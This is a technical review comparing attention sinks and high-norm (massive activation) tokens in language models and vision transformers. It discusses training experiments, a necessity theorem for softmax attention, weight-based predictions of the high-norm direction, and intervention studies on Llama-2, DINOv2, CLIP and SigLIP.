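### How training determines when and where sinks form

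The softmax constraint is present from the first training step, but in Gu and colleagues' standard set-up, sinks appeared only between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, and training for the same number of steps on much less data prevented them.

Raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 41%. At 5.0 the sinks were gone, but the model had also largely failed to learn, with a loss of 5.24. Models therefore learn sinks when training goes well, and the architecture alone does not produce them.

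The sink also doesn't have to be the first token. Gu and colleagues moved it by changing the training data:

- When the first token of each training text was random, the sink stayed there and grew stronger, at 27% of heads.
- When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second, with 14% of heads against 2% for the first.
- When a fixed token always occupied the second or third position, the sink moved to that token.

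A random or constant token contains little information about the rest of the text, so a model loses little by using it as a sink. It is unclear why the second of two random tokens was a better choice than the first.

The training objective can also change which token becomes the sink. In prefix language modelling, the model doesn't have to predict the first few tokens. When Gu and colleagues used a prefix of five tokens, a single token still became the sink, but it could be any of the five. Prefix language models usually let the prefix tokens attend to each other in both directions, as patches do in a vision transformer, so this is the closest of their experiments to an image model.

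A sink also needs some feature that makes queries attend to it. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key has a smaller norm than other keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and this alignment produces the high logits. A model without position embeddings still had sinks in 20% of its heads, presumably because the causal mask makes the first token the only one that attends only to itself.

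Gu and colleagues removed this difference by giving models a text made of one repeated token. Llama and Mistral encode position only in queries and keys, so every token averages identical values and, within each layer, all tokens have the same vector. The sink on the first token vanished in these models. GPT-2 XL adds a learned position vector to each token, and 62% of its heads kept their sink. The original vision transformer also adds learned position vectors, so it could use position to distinguish a sink token even in a uniform image.

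### A task that no softmax model can do without a sink

These experiments show what trained models do, not whether a different model could work without sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax transformers need sinks for one kind of task.

The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence begins with a start token that has no content. Another token, at a random position $j$, is the trigger. All tokens except the start token contain random numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The model should output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it should output the average of all tokens up to that point, leaving out the start token:

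$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}$$

For a single attention layer with one head, the theorem covers every position except the trigger. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's worst error is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all these positions give the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their attention.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

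1. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector is nearly zero.
2. Suppose another position, which should also output zero, gives noticeable attention to an ordinary token. That token's value must then be nearly zero as well. Other values can't cancel it out, because the model must also output zero in short sequences without those other tokens, where the token's softmax weight is at least as large.
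3. If this happens with more than negligible probability, the value matrix must nearly erase a whole range of tokens, including two that differ clearly in a single coordinate.
4. Put each of these two tokens between the start token and a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model has erased the difference. It can only change how strongly it weights the trigger's own value, which moves the output along one direction and can't produce both averages.

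For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved a weaker result, that at least one position in at least one layer must have a sink. He also constructed a ReLU attention layer that solves the task perfectly without a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one.

His experiments used sequences of 16 tokens. A trained single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the start token wherever the correct output was zero, and this hardly varied across 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU model solved the task about equally well with almost no attention on the start token. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink while others had strong ones, which the weaker theorem allows.

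The theorem is about this task, and nobody has proved that language modelling contains a similar one. The apostrophe head makes that plausible, but a real model can still work with small unwanted updates, which later layers can correct, whereas the theorem requires the worst-case error to be tiny. The multi-layer proof also leaves out MLPs and residual connections. Still, the theorem applies to every possible setting of the weights, which makes it stronger than the earlier claim that sinks must be necessary because many circuits produce them. It is also consistent with gated attention models avoiding sinks, because gating gives a head another way to output zero.

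### What each explanation predicts for an image model

Vision transformers have softmax and residual connections but no causal mask, and they aren't trained to predict the next token. The table shows which parts of each explanation still apply.

| Explanation | Needs only softmax and residual connections | Also needs a causal mask or next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to add | Heads need a target with a near-zero value | The first token is the easiest target |
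| Over-mixing | Repeated attention makes tokens more alike | The sink can't pass on changes in other tokens |
| Training conditions | Sinks form only after effective training | Tokens near the start become sinks |
| Necessity theorem | Outputting zero requires somewhere to put attention | The first step of the proof |

Barbero and colleagues point to earlier studies that found a no-op pattern much like a sink in BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. Sinks can therefore form without causal masking or next-token prediction.

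If heads need a way to add nothing, image models should have sinks with near-zero values, and these should disappear with sigmoid attention or an attention bias whose value is zero. The sinks could be anywhere in the image. The model usually needs [CLS] for the summary, so a background patch that resembles its neighbours would be a better sink, because less information would be lost. This explanation doesn't depend on norms, so a model such as DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, would contradict it only if DINO's heads also had no sinks or other way of adding nothing.

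If sinks limit over-mixing, they should become more common with more layers and more patches. OpenCLIP-B fits this prediction poorly because it has high-norm tokens with only 12 layers and typically 196 patches, though sinks may appear at different sequence lengths in images than in text.

A sink would also have to work differently in an image model, where no causal mask stops it from attending to every patch. Suppose it attends equally to 196 patches in one layer and receives 99% of every patch's attention in the next. A change in any patch then reaches every other patch through the sink with a weight of $0.99/196$, about the same as if all patches had attended to each other equally. The sink would prevent mixing only if its value were near zero or hardly depended on the image. Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the tokens' distances from their average, so a sink that gave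 every token a fixed value would be compatible with this explanation, but one that spread information about the particular image would not.

If training conditions decide where sinks form, the training objective should affect their location more than sequence position does. Sinks should appear on the patches whose content matters least for reducing the loss. The lack of high-norm tokens in masked autoencoders fits this prediction. DINOv2 fits it less well, unless its patch-level loss on plain background is so low that the model can discard the content of those patches.

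**The necessity theorem** doesn't carry over directly, because its first step relies on a start token that can attend only to itself. Its conclusion probably survives, though. Without a causal mask, the output at a position that should do nothing is proportional to

$$\sum_k e^{s_k}\, V x_k$$

where $s_k$ is the logit for token $k$ and $V$ is the value matrix. Changing the content of one other token changes only that token's term. For the sum to stay at zero, either $V$ must ignore the content, which would make the average at the trigger impossible, or the token's weight must be close to zero. This leaves only a token without content to receive the attention. The argument covers an output of exactly zero and a single layer, so it is a sketch and not a proof.

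For vision transformers, this suggests that sinks should appear mainly in heads that act on some inputs and do nothing on others. If no input token is free of content, the model would have to use a patch as the sink and lose its content, and adding a register should make that unnecessary. These predictions are about no-op sinks, so if sinks in image models turn out to make large, image-specific updates, the theorem does not explain them.

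## Are high-norm tokens built the same way in language and vision models?

Language and vision models might both need tokens that absorb surplus attention, but form those tokens in different ways. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* is a good starting point for comparing them because it applies the same measurements and interventions to both. Later studies traced the large activations to particular weights, neurons and channels, mostly in one kind of model at a time.

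### Where the large values are

The paper calls an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer's output has about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is 2,622, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations always lie in channels 1415 and 2533. Llama-2-13B and Mixtral also have two such channels each.

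The affected tokens vary more between language models. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token has massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has them, and in Mixtral, some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", have them as well. In both Llama models, the massive activations appear within a single early layer (layer 2 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 4 of 40 in the 13B model) and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

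CLIP and DINOv2 at size L also had fewer than four massive activations per image, again in fixed channels. But the activations appeared in different patches from image to image, and much later in the network, at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP.

The paper tests whether the models need these values by changing them once, in the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

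| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B: perplexity / accuracy | Llama-2-13B: perplexity / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 / 68.95% | 4.88 / 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite / 36.75% | 5,729 / 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 / 68.94% | 4.88 / 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zeroing a handful of activations left the models unable to answer the questions. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Similarly, CLIP-L's accuracy on ImageNet fell significantly when its two largest activations were set to zero, but hardly changed when they were set to their average values.

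Later layers in both kinds of model therefore depend on the large values, but not on how those values vary between inputs. This test does not change the token's other coordinates, so it cannot show whether they also hold useful information.

### Replacing whole registers with constants

A test on DINOv2 models trained with registers goes further by fixing every coordinate, replacing all four registers after every layer with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet images. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small model, 84.8% to 85.0% in the base model, and 86.3% to 86.2% in the large model, and stayed at 87.0% in the giant model. Masked autoencoders have an extra token that works like a register, and fixing it in the same way did not change the accuracy of the three models tested.

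Parodi and Segado's similar test covered only small models and the last layer. The giant model evidently doesn't need image-specific registers for classification either, at any layer. Lappe and Giese found that its register output varies between images. This variation must come from differences in attention to the registers, or from image content that classification doesn't require.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* concludes that registers act as fixed biases, an alternative to Darcet and colleagues' view that they collect global information. The evidence supports this for ImageNet classification, but the experiment did not include segmentation or depth estimation, which might depend more on what the registers contain.

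### Predicting the direction from the weights

If a high-norm token is nearly the same in every image, it should be predictable from the network's weights alone. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) tried to make this prediction for DINOv2's giant model in *SINDER*. On 500 ImageNet images, the model's high-norm patches had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others. Two high-norm patches in the same image pointed 3.1 degrees apart on average, while patches in general were 72.8 degrees apart. The average high-norm direction differed by 5.5 degrees between images.

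Their prediction uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate stretches:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The matrix turns each input direction $v_k$ into an output direction $u_k$ and multiplies its length by $\sigma_k$. The leading left singular vector, $u_1$, is the output direction that is stretched the most. Repeated stretching makes such a direction dominant. For example, if every layer doubled one coordinate and left another unchanged, ten layers would turn the vector (1, 1) into (1024, 1).

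A transformer layer is not a matrix, so Wang and colleagues approximated it by one:

1. They assumed that the input is a single token. Softmax then gives it a weight of 1, and the attention step reduces to multiplication by the value and output matrices. Ignoring the division in layer normalisation, this gives a matrix $A$.
2. They ran the nonlinear part of the MLP on 100,000 random inputs and fitted a matrix to the results, which gave a matrix $C$ for the whole MLP step.
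3. With the residual connections, the layer becomes $E = (I + C)(I + A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
4. They multiplied the matrices of all layers up to layer $i$ to get $G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$, and took its leading left singular vector as the prediction.

This vector was very close to the actual direction of the high-norm patches after layer 20, but matched it less well between layers 15 and 19, where high norms first become visible. When Wang and colleagues lowered the largest singular values of the model's weight matrices, the high norms shrank, so the link is at least partly causal.

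They also used this link to repair the model. They trained only the singular values in the ten layers before the first affected one, pulling each high-norm patch towards a weighted average of its neighbours. The training used 30,000 images and took about six hours on one GPU. On Potsdam-3, a set of aerial photographs, the repair raised the score for segmentation without labels from 67.0 to 70.3, compared with 61.0 for the DINOv2 model trained with registers. With a supervised probe on the same images, the model with registers scored higher, at 80.0 compared with 77.4 for the repaired model.

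The theory predicts the direction of high-norm tokens but not which patches will become them. Every patch passes through the same matrices, yet about 98% of patches keep a normal norm. Something nonlinear must select the few whose norms grow, and Jiang and colleagues' register neurons are the obvious candidate.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that high-norm tokens contain almost no information about the image, whether local or global. Their angles don't justify this. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length

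$$2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42$$

which is almost three quarters of the length of an entire ordinary token. This leaves plenty of room for the image content that allowed Darcet and colleagues' classifier to recognise aircraft models.

### What carries over to language models

The same three researchers, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), then tested the theory on language models in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*. They collected every token in Llama-2-7B with a norm above 500, across all layers and positions in 1,000 texts. The angle between two such tokens averaged 3.1 degrees. Averages for seven other models ranged from 1.0 to 8.0 degrees.

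The weights also predicted this direction. In Llama-2-7B, the leading left singular vector of layer 2's matrix was 6.05 degrees from it, and that of layer 31's was 2.93 degrees from it. The high norm appears at layer 2 and disappears at layer 31. A single layer's matrix was enough for the prediction because layers 3 to 30 barely change the token. For DINOv2, the prediction required the product of many layers' matrices, and the direction of the high-norm tokens changes with depth.

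The original theory had no account of how a high norm disappears, so Wang and colleagues added one. They wrote the layer as $I + R$, where $R$ is the part it adds to the residual stream. If the layer nearly cancels a token $x$, then

$$x + Rx \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Rx \approx -x$$

This makes $x$ an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue, so $R$ reverses its direction. Layer 31 has such an eigenvector close to the high-norm direction.

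They also traced the growth in Llama-2-7B to the layer 2 MLP, which raised the average norm of first tokens from 3.49 to 932.25. When they fed this MLP one input direction at a time, only the leading right singular vector of its linear approximation produced a huge output. Tokens in the first position had a large component in this direction, and most had a much smaller component when moved to the second position. Removing the component eliminated the high norms, but the model then wrote random text.

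First tokens and delimiters reach this direction by different routes. Almost any token gets a high norm in the first position, and this depends on attention. A full stop or line break gets one even when the model's attention steps are removed, so the token's own embedding must be enough. Vision transformers have no fixed vocabulary, so they have no exact equivalent of the delimiter route. The closest case is the SigLIP position embedding that already has a very high norm before the first layer.

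Wang and colleagues list several further differences from vision models, but their comparison is mainly with DINOv2-giant:

- **Growth.** They describe the norm as rising gradually in vision transformers and abruptly in language models. Jiang and colleagues found an abrupt rise in DINOv2-L, followed by a drop in the last layer, so this difference doesn't hold for vision models in general.
- **Training.** High-norm tokens were present in Pythia models after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 3%. In DINOv2 they appeared after a third of training.
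- **Size.** Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters all had them, while in DINOv2 only the largest versions did. OpenCLIP-B, however, is a small vision model with high-norm tokens.

They suggest that causal attention may be one of the defining factors, since they found no high-norm tokens in BERT or two related models, which read text in both directions. They also found none among the first tokens of Mistral, which restricts each token's attention to a window of recent tokens. That finding conflicts with *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which lists Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token. More importantly, vision transformers have high-norm tokens without any causal mask. Causal attention can help explain why high norms appear at the first token in language models, but it can't be a general requirement for them.

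### How Llama-2 recognises the first token

Some language models, when asked to repeat one word many times, drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the neurons that create attention sinks. They ranked MLP neurons by the length of the vector each adds to the start token, then zeroed the top-ranked ones to see whether the token's high norm fell. One neuron produced the high norm in LLaMA-1-7B, and two did in each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model. All were in the second or third layer.

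These neurons need a signal that identifies the first token. In Llama-2, the first attention layer provides it. Heads in that layer tend to make each token attend to tokens other than itself, but the causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself. This makes the first token's vector recognisably different, and one MLP neuron can perfectly separate first tokens from later ones.

The mark therefore depends on a token receiving only its own content, rather than on its position. When one word is repeated many times, attention also returns almost only that word's content. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the number of repetitions grows, the last token's vector converges to the vector the word would have alone. In practice, the repeated words activated the same neurons and gained high norms after 450 to 4,000 repetitions, depending on the model. Yona and colleagues prevented this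 in Llama-2 by holding one neuron at its normal level at every token except the first, which changed scores on five standard tests by less than one point.

This also helps explain why Gu and colleagues found no sink on the first token of a text made of one repeated word. If all tokens have the same mark, none stands out. But the account is incomplete, because some words did not activate the neurons in Llama-2 however often they appeared, and Yona and colleagues found this behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama-2.

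Something similar may happen in images. High-norm patches tend to resemble their neighbours, so a head that attends to a patch's surroundings would return something close to the patch's own content, as it does for a repeated word. If register neurons respond to this, which is possible, both kinds of model would be detecting tokens to which attention adds no new information. One could test this by tiling part of an image with copies of a detailed patch. If the neurons became active there, repetition would be the trigger, but if they responded only to plain areas, the parallel with language models would not hold.

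### From one layer to one channel

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied how the parts of one layer combine. In Qwen3-4B, the first token looks ordinary until layer 7, where the normalisation before the MLP produces a much larger output for it than for the other tokens. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length before applying its learned scale, so the difference must come from that scale. The first token's values were concentrated in the channels with the largest scale factors. The MLP then contributes most of the amplification.

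Qwen3-4B doesn't add a special start token, so its massive activation cannot simply come from one fixed embedding. Shi and colleagues found a similar layer in models of other families and sizes. But Wang and colleagues found several layers in Phi-3 Medium where the norm rises, so the rise does not always happen in a single layer.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to one channel of this MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model. The MLP's output has massive activations when this channel's value is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

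The arithmetic of a gated MLP, the type used in Llama and Qwen, shows how one channel can have this effect. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, after passing one of them through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. Suppose the channel has a value $t$ that far exceeds the rest of the input, and that neuron $j$ gives it weights $a_j$ and $b_j$ in the two sums. If $w_j$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, then

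$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx t^2 \sum_{j:\; a_j t > 0} a_j b_j\, w_j$$

Doubling $t$ makes the output four times as large. A few neurons with large weights dominate the sum, and Mao and colleagues report that these neurons' output vectors already have the shape of massive activations.

Neurons in the original vision transformer are ungated, meaning that each uses only one weighted sum, so doubling a large input doubles the output. This might be one reason the values in high-norm tokens are usually smaller in vision models than in language models. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Medium also has ungated neurons, and some of its tokens have norms above 3,000.

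These accounts could all describe parts of one process, in which a learned scale enlarges a channel, a few neurons respond to it, and their outputs add up in the same few coordinates. However, the accounts come from different models. For vision, Jiang and colleagues' results support only the last step, since the register neurons in OpenCLIP have large output weights in the same coordinates. Jiang and colleagues did not identify which input channel or direction activates these neurons.

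### Outlier channels in CLIP are a separate finding

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, found unusually large coordinates in the final image vectors of CLIP models that perform well on unfamiliar kinds of images. They compared the coordinates of one summary vector per image, not the norms of different tokens, so their finding is about channels. They found the same pattern in convolutional CLIP models. By one common definition, Llama-2-7B has 10 outlier channels and Llama-2-13B has 25, and none of these channels has massive activations.

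Crabbé and colleagues call massive activations "closely related" to outlier features and suggest that both result from training on large, varied datasets. Their evidence is that both were missing from models trained only on ImageNet. For massive activations, this evidence doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective, because the ImageNet-trained vision transformer that lacked them was a masked autoencoder. DINOv2-S was trained on a much larger dataset and has no massive activations either, so varied data is not enough to produce them.

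### A point-by-point comparison

| Property | Language models | Vision models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component that adds the norm | An MLP | An MLP in OpenCLIP-B and DINOv2-L | Alike |
| Depth | Layer 2 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, layer 4 of 40 in Llama-2-13B | Halfway or later in OpenCLIP-B, CLIP-L and DINOv2-L | Different |
| Neurons responsible | One or two in four models | About 10 in OpenCLIP-B, fewer than 25 in the main layer of DINOv2-L | Alike in being few |
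| Channels with massive values | Two fixed channels in Llama-2 and Mixtral | A few fixed channels in CLIP-L and DINOv2-L | Alike |
| Tokens affected | The first token, sometimes delimiters and minor words | Varying patches, often in uniform areas | Different |
| Signal that activates the neurons | In Llama-2, a mark from the first attention layer | Not identified | Unmeasured |
| Dependence of the largest values on content | Averages work as well | Averages work almost as well in CLIP-L | Alike |
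| Direction across layers | Nearly constant | Changes in DINOv2-giant | Different |
| Effect of removal | Llama-2 falls to the level of guessing | OpenCLIP-B falls from 71.3% to 55.6% on ImageNet | Different in degree |
| Start during training | By about 3% of training in Pythia | After a third of training in DINOv2-giant | Different |

Language and vision models are mostly similar in how they produce a long vector, but differ in when they produce it and on which token. The similarities might be weaker evidence of a common origin than they seem. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so before the final projection its output can't be longer than the longest of them. An MLP neuron has no such limit, because its activation can grow with its input. A network that produces one very long vector would therefore probably build it in an MLP, whatever the vector was for.

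Some of the differences may also be related. In Llama-2, the causal mask makes the first token identifiable after one attention layer. A vision transformer has to identify which patches are dispensable, which may take half the network. This would explain why high norms appear at different depths even if they serve the same purpose. Models trained with registers offer a test, because a register is identifiable from the start. If finding a suitable token causes the delay, a register's norm should jump in an earlier layer than an outlier patch's norm does in the same architecture.

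The row on removal is the least certain, because the experiments differ in what they removed and how they measured the damage. Researchers zeroed the massive activations themselves in Llama-2, but in OpenCLIP-B they zeroed the neurons that produce them. The language models were tested on predicting text or answering questions, while OpenCLIP-B was tested only on choosing a label for each image. A fairer comparison would zero the neurons in both kinds of model and measure how much the output of each later layer changed.

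## Does a token's high norm cause the attention it receives?

High-norm tokens are often also attention sinks. *SinkPruner* (2026), which presents a method for discarding redundant image tokens, compares maps of patch norms with maps of [CLS] attention and concludes from their overlap that the high norms distort the attention. But the maps would also overlap if attention produced the norms, or if something else produced both. There is also reason to doubt that a token's norm directly affects the attention it receives, since normalisation removes a vector's length before the attention step can use it.

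### What normalisation leaves of a spike

Take a token with four coordinates, (1, 1, 1, 1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged. If an MLP raises the first coordinate to 100, the result is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(100, 1, 1, 1) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{10003}}\,(100, 1, 1, 1) \approx (2,\; 0.02,\; 0.02,\; 0.02)$$

Doubling the spike to 200 gives about (2, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Raising the coordinate from 1 to 100 turns the vector by 59 degrees, but raising it from 100 to 200 turns the vector by only half a degree.

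A spike can therefore affect attention by fixing the token's direction, but not through its size. Once the spike dominates the token's other coordinates, the token's key is close to a fixed multiple of one column of the key matrix. The token becomes a sink in heads whose queries point towards that column. It may receive little attention in other heads of the same layer, although its norm is the same.

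When Jiang and colleagues moved register neurons' activations, the high norm and the attention moved together. However, these neurons add vectors in nearly fixed directions, so the edit changed the direction of the patch's vector as well as its length. This shows that the added vector attracts attention, but not that its length is the reason.

### Corner tokens in DINOv2

*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* tries to separate length from direction. It is a blog post, not a paper, and it gives no sample sizes for its experiments, so its exact figures need independent confirmation. Its main case is DINOv2 at size B, with layers numbered 0 to 11. It measures a sink by adding up the attention that token $j$ receives from all $N$ tokens:

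$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

The average of $c_j$ is 1. In this model, the same four patches in the top left corner of every image become sinks, and the strongest receives up to 292 times as much attention as the median token.

According to the post, the process starts with the position embeddings. Those of the four corner patches point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for other positions. Exchanging them with the embeddings of central patches moved both the attention and the high norms to the centre:

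| | Corner attention | Centre attention | Corner norm | Centre norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3 | 1.0 | 452.3 | 14.8 |
| Embeddings exchanged | 1.7 | 79.8 | 14.2 | 439.9 |

Setting all position embeddings to zero removed the sinks, so position embeddings determine where the sinks form in this model, whatever the image shows there.

Over the next layers, the four tokens' similarity to each other falls from 0.88 to 0.45 as image content mixes in, then rises to 0.93, while their similarity to other tokens drops from 0.82 to 0.19. Their norms remain ordinary until layer 8, where the MLP raises them from 7.78 to 407.0. Blocking attention at the sink positions in layers 0 to 3 prevented 98% of this increase.

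The post attributes the growing similarity to the attention concentrated on the corners. Attention to a corner token changes the tokens that attend to it. The corner token's own vector can change only through what it attends to and through the MLP, so the explanation works only if the corner tokens attend to themselves and to each other.

Three interventions at layer 9 then tested what attracts attention after the jump:

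- Exchanging the directions of the keys of sink and ordinary tokens moved 99% of the attention.
- Exchanging only the lengths of the keys changed attention by less than 2%.
- Making ordinary tokens 50 times as long did not attract attention to them, and attention to the sinks fell by 4.5%.

The post concludes that the usual explanation is backwards, and that high norms and sinks are both effects of the directions set by the position embeddings. The interventions support only part of this. The keys of sink tokens were only 1.07 times as long as other keys, so swapping lengths could have had little effect. Their alignment with the queries was 0.81, against 0.08 for other tokens, so it is unsurprising that attention followed direction. The third result follows almost directly from normalisation, which cancels uniform stretching. The post attributes the small drop to the inflation disrupting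 the learned direction, but uniform stretching would not change the direction of the normalised vector.

None of the three tests shows where the direction that attracted attention came from. By layer 9, the tokens had already passed through the layer 8 MLP, whose output made up 98.6% of the change to their vectors in that layer. The four tokens then pointed in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and attention was most concentrated after that. The MLP's large output vector could therefore have supplied most of the direction that attracted attention, even though its length did not matter.

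The post's best evidence against high norms causing the attention is that attention had begun to gather on the corner tokens long before layer 8. High norms cannot have caused that early attention, but they may have caused much of the later attention. An experiment would show how much if it stopped the layer 8 MLP from adding its output to the four corner tokens and then measured attention in layer 9.

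The post also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the jump. It describes the sinks' norms as 48 times higher in one place and 407 times higher in another, while the table above implies a ratio of about 31. The 407 is probably the absolute norm after layer 8, mistaken for a ratio. The inconsistency doesn't affect the main argument, because the jump is large by any of these figures.

### Different sinks in CLIP, SigLIP and DiT

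The post contrasts DINOv2 with three other kinds of model. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images and captions, but has no [CLS] token. DiT is a transformer that generates images by gradually removing noise.

| Model | Where sinks form | Strongest sink relative to the median | Growth in norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Four patches in the top left corner | 292 | 48 times |
| SigLIP | Four patches in the bottom left corner | 353 | 5.6 times |
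| CLIP | [CLS], and varying patches in middle layers | 110 | None |
| DiT | Weak, temporary sinks | 3.7 | 1.17 times |

SigLIP has stronger sinks than DINOv2 but much less growth in norm, so norm size doesn't predict sink strength across models. The post attributes the sinks in both models to position embeddings, but blocking attention at sink positions raised norms by 12.5% in SigLIP and lowered them by 80% in DINOv2. Position embeddings may determine which positions become sinks in both models, but early attention affects their norms differently.

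In CLIP, the learned vector that the [CLS] token starts from causes the main sink. Setting that vector to zero removed 99% of the attention to [CLS], while removing the position embedding of [CLS] changed the attention by only 0.5%. The patch sinks in CLIP's middle layers are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.996 to 0.999, and attend mainly to each other. Zeroing up to eight of them left accuracy at about 54%.

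The post attributes the difference between SigLIP and CLIP to SigLIP's lack of a [CLS] token, so patches must absorb surplus attention instead. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) offers some independent support. In the SigLIP head it examines, each patch sends about a third of its attention to one particular patch. But the lack of a [CLS] token can't explain sinks on patches in general, because DINOv2 has a [CLS] token and still uses its corner patches as sinks.

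DiT multiplies the output of each attention and MLP step by a learned factor close to zero (about −0.004 for attention and −0.01 for the MLP). The post argues that this prevents sinks from reinforcing themselves. It is doubtful that this applies to diffusion transformers in general. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* describes tokens with unusually high attention in text-to-image models and suppresses them during generation. These models also process a text prompt, so their sinks could be among the text tokens, which an image-only model lacks.

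### Why do the vision studies disagree?

Finding high-norm tokens at fixed corners conflicts with the account that they are redundant background patches, whose positions vary from image to image. Model size could explain much of this conflict, because the post describes DINOv2-B, while most of the evidence for background patches comes from larger models, such as DINOv2-L, DINOv2-giant and the one in *DINOv3*. Position still matters in larger models, where high norms appear more often at some grid positions than at others. Position alone may determine which token becomes the sink in the base model, while image content may also play a part in the larger ones. Exchanging position embeddings in the giant model would test this. If the high norms followed the embeddings only some of the time, position would be a partial cause.

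The DINOv2-B result also seems to conflict with the finding by Baxevanakis and colleagues that this model has no outliers. They measured norms at the output of the last layer, while the post's highest reported norm, 452.3, is from layer 9. If high norms disappear in the last layer of DINOv2-B, as they do in DINOv2-L, both observations are correct. The post reports that the sink tokens keep their direction to the end of the network, but doesn't give their norm at the output.

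The flat norms in CLIP are harder to reconcile with other findings. Jiang and colleagues saw norms jump at layer 6 of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and used a norm of 75 as the threshold for outliers. Model size can't explain the difference, because the post's CLIP model is also a ViT-B.

The two results may differ because the CLIP models were trained on different data. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 was trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, and the post doesn't identify its version of CLIP. Or the post may report the norm of [CLS] or an average over tokens, which would hide a few high-norm patches in the middle layers. The post's description supports this second explanation, because the varying, nearly identical patch sinks it reports in those layers closely resemble OpenCLIP's high-norm patches. Plotting the largest patch norm after every layer for both models would settle which explanation is right.

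### Language models can have sinks without massive activations

Language-model researchers have gone further by changing the architecture before training. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. One of these experiments produced the earlier result, in which an extra normalisation shrank the largest activation without reducing sinks. The table shows others.

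| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

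DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each coordinate separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the token (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (1, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76). The spike no longer shrinks the other coordinates, so a model can't use it to turn different tokens into nearly the same vector. Massive activations almost disappeared from the model with DynamicTanh, but the share of heads with a sink rose. These heads still used the first token as the sink, so it must have acquired a suitable direction in another way.

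In the model trained only on later positions, by contrast, the largest activation was ten times the usual size, but far fewer heads had a sink. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens when a model has to predict from short contexts. Larger activations did not bring more sinks in this model or in the one trained without weight decay. Both results fit the effect of normalisation, because once a spike dominates a vector, making it larger barely changes the normalised vector.

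The results from these models don't rule out a role for massive activations in ordinary language models. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues traced how such activations lead to sinks. The input to attention is nearly constant for the affected tokens, so their keys lie in a space of only one or two dimensions. The queries of other tokens lie closer to these keys than to ordinary ones only in heads that have a sink.

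The effect of head size fits this explanation. A head with only 8 dimensions has little room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys, and only 4.1% of heads had a sink at that size. But the smaller heads also reduced the total capacity of the attention layers. When Sun and colleagues kept that capacity constant by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11.0% of heads had a sink, still far below the 46.0% for 32 heads of 128 dimensions.

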